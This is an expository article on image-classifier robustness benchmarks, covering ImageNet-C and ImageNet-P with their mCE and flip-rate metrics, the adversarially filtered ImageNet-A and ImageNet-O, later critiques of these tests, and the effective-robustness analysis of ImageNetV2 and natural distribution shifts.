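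A program applies each type at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each of the 50,000 validation images, or 3.75 million images in total. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption from image to image, so each foggy image, for example, has its own cloud pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". Some later researchers have found that severity 5 changes the images too drastically, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out for that reason.

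All of these corruptions are synthetic, so a classifier that handles computer-generated snow may not handle real snow. Researchers studied this question in 2020.

Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four more corruption types for tuning a method before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (as from rain or mud on a lens) and saturation. They also made smaller versions of the benchmark, such as CIFAR-10-C, for quicker experiments. In the 2018 version of the paper, they warned that results on 32-by-32-pixel images had not predicted corruption robustness on larger ones.

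ImageNet-C is for testing only. People cope well with corruptions they have never seen, such as a new Instagram filter, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure the same ability in classifiers. They allow researchers to train on any other images and with other distortions, such as uniform noise. They discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does to state it clearly.

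That rule covers only corruptions that researchers add on purpose. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues point out that large web image datasets already contain blur and JPEG artefacts, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on those datasets. The protocol also assumes that the classifier stays fixed during the test, whereas Schneider, Rusak and colleagues let it adapt to unlabelled corrupted images.

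### Corruption Error and its relative version

A plain average of error rates would mix easy corruptions with hard ones. Fog, for instance, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. For corruption c, let E_{s,c} be the model's top-1 error at severity s, and A_{s,c} be AlexNet's. The Corruption Error is

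CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (A_{1,c} + … + A_{5,c}).

The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE_c values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A model can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on all pictures, clean or corrupted. To isolate the effect of the corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error on clean images from every term:

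Relative CE_c = [(E_{1,c} − E_clean) + … + (E_{5,c} − E_clean)] / [(A_{1,c} − A_clean) + … + (A_{5,c} − A_clean)].

The relative mCE is the average of the 15 results. The two scores can move in opposite directions, as they do for motion blur. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network designed in 2015.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error with motion blur | 78.6% | 61.3% |
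| Increase in error | 35.1 points | 37.4 points |

ResNet-50's Corruption Error for motion blur is 61.3/78.6, or 78%. Its relative Corruption Error is 37.4/35.1, or 107%. ResNet-50 mislabels fewer blurred pictures than AlexNet but loses slightly more accuracy when pictures are blurred. The averages over all 15 corruptions show the same pattern, with an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0.

Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from such figures that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the lower mCE mostly reflects better overall accuracy. This conclusion depends on measuring the accuracy lost to corruption in percentage points. AlexNet classified only 56.5% of the clean images correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose than ResNet.

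Laugros and colleagues instead divide accuracy on altered pictures by accuracy on clean ones. The ImageNet-C results imply an average accuracy on corrupted pictures of about 21% for AlexNet and 39% for ResNet-50. AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%, so by this measure robustness had improved considerably. Even so, ResNet-50 mislabelled about 61% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 24% of the clean ones.

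### Which networks and methods did better

The table shows results for networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested without any special training against corruptions.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
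| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Accuracy doesn't explain all of these differences. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE. ResNeXt-50 beats ResNet-50 by one point on clean images but by 8.5 points on mCE. DenseNets and ResNeXts combine the outputs of more layers or parallel branches than ResNets do, and Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that this redundancy makes them more robust to corruption. The larger version of each design also did better than the smaller one. Because the networks differ in several ways, these comparisons can't establish which difference mattered. They do show that the paper's headline claim of negligible progress applies to the step from AlexNet to ResNet, and that some designs available in 2018 were already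 more robust than ResNets.

Three other approaches lowered the mCE from ResNet-50's 76.7:

- Histogram equalisation, which evens out the contrast in each part of a picture before the network sees it, lowered the score to 74.5.
- Multiscale networks, which process a picture at several resolutions at once, scored 73.3 and 73.6, although they made slightly more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images.
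- Training on a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures gave 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues had devised this method, which redraws the training pictures in other visual styles so that the network relies less on texture.

Some plausible ways to improve robustness failed. When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from each picture before classifying it, the mCE rose to 82.1. They suspect that the filter also erased fine detail from pictures without noise, which increased errors on other corruptions by more than it reduced errors on noise. A test with only noisy pictures might have missed this. Using smaller networks did not help either. CondenseNet, a compact network with a clean error of 26.3%, had an mCE of 80.8, and an even smaller version had an mCE of 84.6.

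Hendrycks and Dietterich called existing "superhuman" classifiers "decidedly subhuman". They did not test people on ImageNet-C, so their comparison with humans relies on earlier experiments such as Dodge and Karam's.

### ImageNet-P and the dataset it replaced

ImageNet-P measures how stable a classifier's predictions are when an image changes slightly. For each validation image, it has sequences of more than 30 frames in which the picture changes very little at each step, for example by sliding one pixel to the left. There are ten types of change, including small rotations, changes in brightness and faint noise. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's top prediction changes. If its predictions for five successive frames are cat, cat, dog, cat and cat, the prediction changes at two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 50%. In noise sequences, the frames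 do not follow on from each other, so each is compared with the clean picture instead.

A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten types. As the picture gradually changed in size, ResNet-18's first choice changed at 15.6% of the steps and AlexNet's at 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate for scale is 66%. A second score compares the classifier's five best guesses in the same way.

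Progress on this test was much clearer, with mFR falling from 58.0 for ResNet-50 to 43.2 for ResNeXt-101. Models also ranked differently than on ImageNet-C. VGG-19 was more stable than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but had a worse mCE. A low flip rate does not imply accuracy, however, since a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a flip rate of zero.

Hendrycks and Dietterich were surprised to find that adversarial logit pairing lowered the flip probability by 41% on a reduced version of ImageNet-P. This defence against adversarial examples had already failed against stronger attacks, so a method can help with ordinary image changes even if it doesn't stop an attacker.

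The first version of the paper had a different second dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, paired ImageNet-C with Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. It tested two abilities:

- For style robustness, a network trained on every other company's icons and then had to classify Microsoft's. Three networks were right 49% to 58% of the time. When the held-out icons were only other versions of familiar ones, the same designs reached 97% to 98%.
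- For subtype robustness, the network had to recognise unfamiliar members of a known class, such as a duck as a bird when its training set contained no ducks. Accuracy was 58% to 60%.

The main networks have the same ImageNet-C scores in both versions of the paper. Icons-50 required researchers to train a new network for each test, whereas ImageNet-P, like ImageNet-C, works with any trained ImageNet classifier. The published paper keeps a subtype test on photographs in an appendix, and the download page lists Icons-50 as coming "from an older draft". Hendrycks tested unfamiliar styles again in 2020 with ImageNet-R.

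### AlexNet as the yardstick

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so one point of error on brightness changes the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. A method that lowered a model's error on brightness by 5 points and raised it on impulse noise by 6 would increase the model's average error but reduce its mCE. In the relative mCE, a point on brightness counts nearly four times as much as a point on impulse noise.

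Hendrycks and Dietterich say in the paper that any baseline will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mCE is a plain average of error rates. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses the always-wrong baseline and also includes the four tuning corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the mCE formula without specifying a baseline model.

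This flexibility makes published scores easy to misread. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 with AlexNet as the baseline and about 61 with the imaginary one. Even papers that use AlexNet aren't always consistent with each other. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had prepared the images in slightly different ways, and takes its AlexNet figures from another paper.

On their download page, Hendrycks and Dietterich warn readers about one such case. Lopes and colleagues' method lowered the mCE of their own ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 74.3, a gain of 6.3 points. Compared with the usual ResNet-50, the gain would appear to be only 2.4 points. As with detectors, each method needs a baseline on the same network. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) also lists AlexNet's error on every corruption to six decimal places, which lets readers convert scores between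 baselines.

### JPEG compression of every image

Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. They state in the paper that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has some compression damage.

Compression can hide most of the benefit of training on noise. Ford and colleagues tested a network called Inception v3, with and without training on Gaussian noise, on both the compressed ImageNet-C files and pictures corrupted in memory and passed straight to the classifier without being saved. Noise training raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files.

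It also hid some of the harm from noise training. In the heaviest fog, noise training lowered the network's accuracy by 11 points when the fog was applied in memory, but by fewer than 3 points on the files.

Hendrycks and Dietterich still strongly prefer the saved files because everyone then tests on the same pictures, whereas corruptions computed in memory use fresh random numbers and may depend on the software. That is a good reason for a benchmark, and real cameras also compress pictures that already contain noise. But a score on the compressed files doesn't show how well a network handles noise alone. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports the two kinds of test separately.

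### Overlapping corruptions and look-alike training

Laugros and colleagues object to ImageNet-C's choice of corruptions, which includes three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotation, shifted images or partly hidden objects. To test whether the similar types were redundant, they trained networks on one type and tested them on others. An ordinary network kept 79% of its accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, a close relative of impulse noise, while a network trained on Gaussian noise kept 98%. The blurs also overlapped. Every network trained on one blur kept at least 89% of its accuracy on the other three.

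If this holds in general, 7 of the 15 corruptions measure only about two separate abilities. However, the networks had to distinguish only five broad classes, such as birds and dogs. Vasiljevic and colleagues had also found that training on one type of blur did not carry over well to others. ImageNet-P fills part of the gap because it includes rotated and shifted pictures.

Overlap is a bigger problem when it is between the test corruptions and the training data. Many methods for improving robustness use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that excluding the exact test corruptions from training isn't enough. In one experiment, they trained networks on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, which looked much like motion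 blur. These networks improved markedly on motion blur without having trained on it, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

Mintun and colleagues then measured this similarity. They ran pictures through a trained network before and after a change, and used the average difference in its last hidden layer, f, to describe the change. Their distance between an augmentation method and a corruption c is

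min_{a∈A} ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖,

where A is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces. They take the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise. Across 512 combinations of simple alterations, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

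To see how well the gains carried over to new corruptions, they built ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C by their measure, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric sine waves. They set the severities so that both benchmarks were about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives average error rates, with corruptions applied in memory.

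| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 and 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

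Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost almost all of its advantage, while AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, kept more than half. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent change between the two benchmarks, which supports the explanation that the advantages shrank because the augmentations had resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions.

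ImageNet-C-bar is a demanding test of generalisation, because Mintun and colleagues chose its corruptions to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make particular methods look bad. But checkerboards and sine waves are rarer in photographs than blur or fog, and a method that helps only with common corruptions may still be useful. The results undermine the expectation, stated in the original ImageNet-C paper, that progress on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains". They also depend on the exact selection of corruptions. Without the checkerboards and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have been barely better than ordinary training.

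Mintun and colleagues compare the 15 corruptions to a test set with only 15 examples, and recommend tuning methods on a separate set of dissimilar corruptions. They consider the four tuning types supplied with ImageNet-C too similar to the test types. The experiment by Laugros and colleagues supports this view for noise, since a network trained on speckle noise, one of the four tuning types, kept 97% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise. The 2018 version of the benchmark explicitly allowed researchers to train on the tuning types.

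## 2019: ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, natural images chosen because a model fails on them

A computer program generates the corruptions in ImageNet-C. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues instead collected unaltered photographs and kept only those on which one network, ResNet-50, failed. ImageNet-A tests OOD robustness with objects from the network's 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-O tests OOD detection with objects outside them.

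The title extends the usual meaning of "adversarial example" to unaltered pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues found their examples by searching a very large number of ordinary pictures.

### How adversarial filtration works

Adversarial filtration means building a test set only from unaltered examples that a chosen model gets wrong. Language researchers were already doing this, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody had applied it to images. Hendrycks later used it again for the question set Humanity's Last Exam.

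ImageNet's own test pictures tend to be simple close-ups, and a classifier can get many of them right by using shortcuts. If photographs of hummingbirds often include a feeder, a network can score well on them by recognising feeders. Filtration removes pictures on which such shortcuts work. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues gave this as the technique's purpose in the summary of their paper's final version, published in 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

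The paper illustrates the procedure with the dragonfly class.

| Step | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Download dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, a site where users label pictures of wildlife | 81,413 |
| Remove those that ResNet-50 gets right | 8,925 |
| Limit how often each wrong answer appears | 1,452 |
| Choose by hand | 80 |

The first filter used two ResNet-50s. One had extra training on only the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet classifier with its remaining 800 logits ignored. Each network classified ten crops of every picture. The filter removed a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%, even if it ranked another class higher.

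Networks make some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, far more often than others. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore allowed each confusion to appear at most 15 times. Graduate students then looked through the shortlist for good-quality pictures with a correct label and objects of only one class. Labelling the two datasets took several months.

The 80 dragonflies make up about one in a thousand of the downloaded pictures, and hundreds more would have qualified. Because the selection is so extreme, a score on ImageNet-A does not measure how often a classifier fails on photographs in general.

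Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that every mistake would be serious. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals less about a classifier than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They also left out rare classes such as snow leopards, products that had changed since 2012 such as iPods, and classes that overlap, such as pencil cases and pencil sharpeners.

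ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. Ordinary classifiers usually exceed 90% accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes.

### Failures shared by other networks

The filter guaranteed that ResNet-50 would fail on ImageNet-A, so the main finding is that other networks fail on the same images. DenseNet-121 was not used in the filtering and gets only 2.2% of them right, when guessing would get 0.5%. VGG-19 scores 2.1% and AlexNet 1.8%. The results also list a ResNet-50 at 2.2%, which must be a separately trained copy because the networks used as filters should score zero.

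DenseNet-121 also failed on many of the pictures that ResNet-50 missed, so the two networks' failures are related. Part of the overlap arises because a blurred or half-hidden object is harder for any observer to recognise. But in a later test, described below, two people each recognised more than three-quarters of a sample of closely framed objects from ImageNet-A, far more than the best network did. The networks therefore probably also share weaknesses that people don't have.

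Shared weaknesses also matter for security. An attacker who can send any picture to a classifier can attack it with photographs that fool a public network, without computing a perturbation or knowing how the classifier works.

Object detectors, which locate and label every object in a picture, share weaknesses too. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, used the detector EfficientDet-D7 to find 43,860 photographs containing confident mistakes, of which 7,934 remained after human checks. The detector's mean average precision, the standard score for this task, was 53.4 on an ordinary test set and 13.6 on the filtered one. Six other detectors also did worse on the filtered pictures, and four of them lost about 70% of their score.

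### The mistakes in ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate pictures and describe several recurring kinds of mistake:

- Networks name objects whose essential parts are missing. One labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.
- They rely too heavily on colour and texture, as when a black and white dragonfly becomes a skunk.
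- They associate backgrounds with objects, such as snow with shovels, wood with nails and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.
- They stretch a class too far, so that shadows become sundials and digital clocks become calculators.
- Their answers change erratically when the scene changes slightly. In different pictures of a swimming alligator, networks saw a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These explanations come from looking at the pictures. To confirm that snow makes the model answer "shovel", for example, a researcher would have to remove the snow and see whether the answer changes. Other researchers later ran such experiments on backgrounds.

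### What raised the scores

Methods that help on other robustness tests did little on ImageNet-A. Training on adversarial examples or stylised pictures hardly changed accuracy, though stylised pictures had helped on ImageNet-C. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion, was the best data augmentation method and raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3%. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data gave 11.4%.

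Changing the design of the network could help more.

| Network | Main difference in design | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | More layers | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | Adjusts the weight of its internal features to suit each picture | 9.4% |
| Res2Net-50 | Combines features of several sizes within each block of layers | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | The same, with more layers | 22.4% |
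| DeiT-tiny | A transformer, which relates patches across the whole picture | 7.3% |
| DeiT-small | The same, but larger | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | The same, but larger still | 28.2% |

Larger versions of the same architecture did better, as on ImageNet-C, but the best of them classified fewer than a third of the images correctly.

The first version of the paper reported that adding Squeeze-and-Excitation to a ResNeXt-101 raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point on ordinary pictures of the 200 classes, but by about ten points on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the ordinary test set had become too easy to show how much a technique helps. The large gain may also have come from the filter, which kept only images that a model had misclassified.

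### ImageNet-O

For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues started with the full ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the 1,000 that classifiers normally learn. From the remaining classes, they kept images to which a ResNet-50 gave a high maximum softmax probability (MSP), then selected 2,000 by hand. Their classes include "photosphere", the visible surface of a star, and "verdigris", the green coating on weathered copper.

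Earlier tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for ImageNet models used noise, textures or photographs of scenes. A detector could recognise some of these from simple pixel statistics, without any information about the objects. ImageNet-O's pictures were gathered in the same way as the training pictures, so they differ from them mainly in what they show. Hendrycks and colleagues believed ImageNet-O was the first OOD dataset made specifically for ImageNet models.

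A detector has to separate the 2,000 pictures from the 10,000 ordinary validation pictures of 200 chosen classes. The unfamiliar pictures are the positives, so a detector that guesses has an AUPR of

2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%.

With the MSP as the score, the AUPR was 16.2% for ResNet-50, 16.1% for DenseNet-121 and 15.4% for AlexNet, all slightly worse than guessing. The filter had kept only pictures on which ResNet-50 was confident, and other networks were often confident about them too, sometimes more than they were about ordinary pictures. A ResNet-50 with an added branch to estimate its own confidence did worse still, at 14.3%.

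Better architectures helped less on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. Res2Net-152 reached 23.9% and DeiT-base 24.8%, both close to the guessing level. These results are strong evidence that the MSP can fail on realistic pictures, and that the high AUROCs in the 2016 paper depended on easier test data. They are weaker evidence about detection in general, because the filter specifically selected pictures on which the MSP fails, and a detector based on a different score might do better.

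Hendrycks and colleagues advise against using ImageNet-O to test models trained on the full ImageNet, because those models would have already seen the classes that are meant to be unfamiliar, making the test trivial. Later researchers found labelling errors in ImageNet-O and other OOD test sets.

### Small objects and distracting backgrounds

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small and surrounded by clutter, or appear in unusual places, such as a stingray on a shore. On 100 random pictures, they used a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer. In about 70% of the pictures the network got wrong, the highlighted area did not overlap the object.

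They then asked ten volunteers to crop the pictures to the object. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object, so they repeated the test with the objects kept at roughly their original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, which suggests that about two-thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

ResNet-50 is a poor measure of the effect's size because the filter had fixed its score at zero, so almost any change to the pictures could only raise it. But networks not used in the filtering also improved. ResNeXt-101 went from 5.9% to 34.8%, and the best network in the comparison, a version of EfficientNet-B7, went from 44.7% to 59.6%.

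Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, got similar results without anyone marking the objects. Software normally shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the middle 224 by 224 pixels. When they enlarged each picture before taking the middle, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. The accuracy of ViT-B/32, a transformer not used in the filtering, rose from 9.6% to 24.7%.

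This works because the objects are usually small but near the centre. Taesiri and colleagues tried nine positions in each picture at many scales, and counted a picture as correct if any scale gave the right answer. With ResNet-50, the centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, compared with at most about five points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The ten crops in the original filter presumably varied position but not magnification, which may be why so many pictures that only needed enlarging got through.

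Taesiri and colleagues worry that a network could improve on ImageNet-A just by learning to zoom in on the centre, rather than recognising objects in unusual forms. Zooming did not help CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet, but CLIP already scored 71% without it.

Li and colleagues agree that an ideal classifier should handle small objects and unusual backgrounds. They object on practical grounds that many systems use a separate component to locate objects before classifying them. Someone building such a system would learn little from a classifier's failure to find a tiny dragonfly, but this is a real failure for a classifier that receives whole photographs.

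Much of the difficulty also remains after cropping. Li and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by discarding the smallest objects and any that ResNet-50 recognised once cropped. They framed the remaining 3,286 objects about as closely as in ordinary ImageNet pictures. Two people labelled 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600 correctly, while the best network scored 49.6% on the whole set. The gap is wide, although two people are a very small sample and both had first passed a qualifying test that two other volunteers failed.

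The volunteers also found some faulty pictures in ImageNet-A. One labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and others showed objects from two of the classes. Li and colleagues removed 127 pictures, or 1.7% of the set, which is too few to explain the low scores.

### Comparing models on a filtered test

Filtration can also make comparisons between models misleading. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a model can do well on a filtered test simply by making different mistakes from the model used as the filter.

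Suppose the filter model gets 200 of 1,000 pictures wrong, and those 200 become the test set. Model A makes just as many mistakes, but mostly on other pictures. Model B makes fewer mistakes, but most are on those 200.

| | Mistakes on all 1,000 | Mistakes on the 200 kept | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Model A | 200 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
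| Model B | 150 | 120 | 85% | 40% |

Model B is the most accurate of the three, but Model A scores twice as high on the filtered test. Bowman and Dahl add that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filter model has already mastered them, so a new model can lack those skills without scoring lower. Researchers can partly solve this by also reporting accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set, which still contains the easy pictures.

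Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested these concerns on language tasks. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models, then ranked all 18 on every filtered set. Stronger filter models generally made the tests harder for all the models, so the difficulty transferred. But the rankings changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually fell several places when the filter was built on the same pretrained model.

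On the two datasets with individual annotators' labels, stronger filters also kept more examples on which the annotators had disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may come from ambiguous or wrong labels. The manual review of ImageNet-A partly guards against this.

Taesiri and colleagues' own benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, shows how large the handicap can be with images. It consists of pictures, taken from several existing datasets, that CLIP got wrong at each of 324 combinations of scale and position. CLIP scores 1.9% on it, and a higher-resolution version scores 2.0%. AlexNet, from 2012, scores 7.3%, and a large EfficientNet scores 39.0%. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, CLIP scores 71% and AlexNet 2%.

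The effect was milder in Lau and colleagues' test of object detectors. EfficientDet-D7, the model they used to filter the images, scored higher than the smaller EfficientDet-D4 on the ordinary test (53.4 against 49.3) but slightly lower on the filtered one (13.6 against 15.0).

AlexNet and VGG-19 have quite different designs from ResNet-50, but in 2019 they did as badly on ImageNet-A as ResNet-50's relatives, so similarity to ResNet-50 can't explain most of the low scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* offers another explanation. It plots accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes and finds a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary pictures scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on the ordinary pictures came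 with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

This line is so steep that any slightly better network would gain roughly as much on ImageNet-A as Squeeze-and-Excitation did. That technique added about ten points on ImageNet-A and less than one point of ordinary accuracy, so the result is little evidence of a benefit particular to it.

The bend also means that a filtered test can become easy quickly. On test sets made without a filter, networks lost less accuracy at first, but later networks regained it slowly. The same paper describes Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%.

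## 2020: ImageNet-R and the dispute over synthetic and natural tests

ImageNet-C tests models on synthetic shifts, which an algorithm makes by altering existing images. Natural shifts occur in unaltered images, such as photographs from another country. Synthetic tests are easy to create and control, but they are a good indicator of performance in practice only if models that improve on them also improve on natural shifts. In 2020, two groups with members at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed about whether this happens.

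Rohan Taori and colleagues released early results in late 2019, arguing that gains on synthetic tests rarely carried over to natural ones. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed this with four new datasets, including ImageNet-R. Taori's group then tested models on ImageNet-R and added their response to the full version of their paper, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

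### ImageNetV2

Much of the argument concerned ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the steps behind the original validation set as closely as they could. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original labelling instructions, and sampled 10,000 images from those that passed the workers' review.

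With a perfect copy, a model's accuracy would have changed by about one percentage point at most, through chance. Instead, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0% and ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results closely:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Another possible explanation was that researchers had spent years tuning their models on the same validation images, but then the newest models should have gained the least on the new images. Instead, the slope is above 1, so each extra point on the old set came with slightly more than a point on the new one.

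Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a bias in how researchers had used workers' votes to match the two sets for quality. After correcting for it, they estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Jacob Steinhardt co-authored both this paper and *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which cites the lower figure. The correction makes ImageNetV2 a weaker example of harm from natural shift. It matters less for Taori and colleagues, whose argument depends on how models compare with the trend line rather than on the size of the drop.

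### Effective robustness

Because of that line, a more accurate model will usually do better on ImageNetV2 even if nobody has tried to make it robust. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the trend line's prediction. The table applies Recht and colleagues' line to four invented models.

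| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy | Actual ImageNetV2 accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 |
| Larger network | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary network with method A | 76% | 64.2% | 67.0% | +2.8 points |
| Ordinary network with method B | 60% | 46.4% | 50.0% | +3.6 points |

The larger network has the best accuracy on ImageNetV2 but no effective robustness. Method B has the highest effective robustness but makes the network less accurate on both test sets. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a network. It is +2.8 points for method A and −14.2 for method B. A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness above zero.

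They fitted the line to 78 standard models, which had no robustness training and no extra data. Before fitting, they converted each accuracy a to log(a/(1−a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 68%.

### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, video frames, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. The synthetic shifts included image corruptions, stylised pictures, and adversarial examples.

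Most robustness methods left models close to the trend line on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Among the models outside the standard group, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and to ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For example, on pictures with increased colour saturation, a network trained on such pictures lost 1 point of accuracy and an ordinary one lost 12. On a test that required correct answers across neighbouring video frames, the two networks lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

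Training on adversarial examples gave networks an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one of these video tests. But it made them less accurate overall, and their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had −0.2.

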